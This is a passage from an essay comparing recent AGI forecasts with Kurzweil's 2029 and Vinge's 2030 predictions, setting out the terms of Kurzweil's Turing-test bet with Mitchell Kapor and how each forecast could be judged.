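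| Metaculus, first general AI, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, answers difficult exam and programming questions, and directs a robot to assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI, June 2026 | Most of its expert panel agree that AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

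The institute's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is roughly 40 per cent, so the year by which these experts would give AGI an even chance of arriving is later than 2050.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. Software engineering is one occupation, and an AI that replaced every programmer might still be a poor lawyer or therapist. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the harder Metaculus question requires skill with a robot, which the institute's definition leaves out, yet its predicted date is about eighteen years earlier. The people answering the two questions probably also disagree about how quickly AI will improve. The institute has said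 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Kurzweil's 2029 is no longer extreme compared with these forecasts. It is a few months after the Metaculus estimate for weakly general AI and about three years before the estimate for the harder version. It is still two decades before the experts' date for a machine that surpasses strong professionals at all non-physical work. Vinge's 2030 looks bolder because he was predicting intelligence greater than ours, and an AI that met any of these definitions might fall short of that.

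### What to look for in 2029 and 2030

Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor is the clearest test of his date. Three judges will each hold two-hour typed conversations with four candidates, one machine and three people. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the three people. Kapor wins if no machine has passed by the end of 2029.

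Each judge therefore has eight hours of conversation, long enough to teach the candidates an unfamiliar game or return to something they said an hour earlier. A machine also has to hide some of its abilities, because multiplying large numbers instantly would give it away.

If Kurzweil wins the bet, he will have been right about the Turing test, but his idea of human-level AI also requires a machine to match people across most intellectual work, including long projects that need judgement and continual learning. If a language model achieved both, he would have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method, since he expected most of the software to come from studying the brain. He will clearly have failed if machines still lose a properly run test at the end of 2029. If nobody holds one, Kapor will win the bet, but the result will be little evidence of what AI can do.

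Vinge's forecast has no agreed test, and he died in 2024, so he cannot judge whether a particular system qualifies. The most faithful standard is his requirement that greater-than-human intelligence drive progress. To meet it, some machine, network, enhanced person or combination of these would have to be better than the best unaided people at practically every intellectual task by the end of 2030, and be producing advances much faster than people did before. An AI that excels at mathematics but is unreliable elsewhere would not be enough. Nor would the "symptoms" Vinge expected beforehand, such as automation of higher-level jobs and ever faster spread of new ideas, because these could appear without the event itself.

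If nothing of this kind exists when 2031 begins, Vinge's date will have failed. How much this should count against his judgement depends on what he meant by being surprised. If he would have been surprised only by something he considered less than 10 per cent likely, he gave superhuman intelligence at least a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. A sceptic might have given it 30 per cent. The sceptic would then have given failure a 70 per cent chance and Vinge at most 10 per cent, so the failure would favour the sceptic by at least seven to one.

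Missing the predicted date would not refute the rest of Vinge's argument. Superhuman intelligence could still arrive in 2035 and have all the effects he described. He also allowed that it might never come, and in 1998 he ranked that second among the likely outcomes. The reason for the delay would matter more than the date. If AI research had slowed because software became too complicated to manage, that would support the alternative he took most seriously. If governments had stopped companies from training more powerful systems, that would count against his claim that nobody could prevent the singularity.
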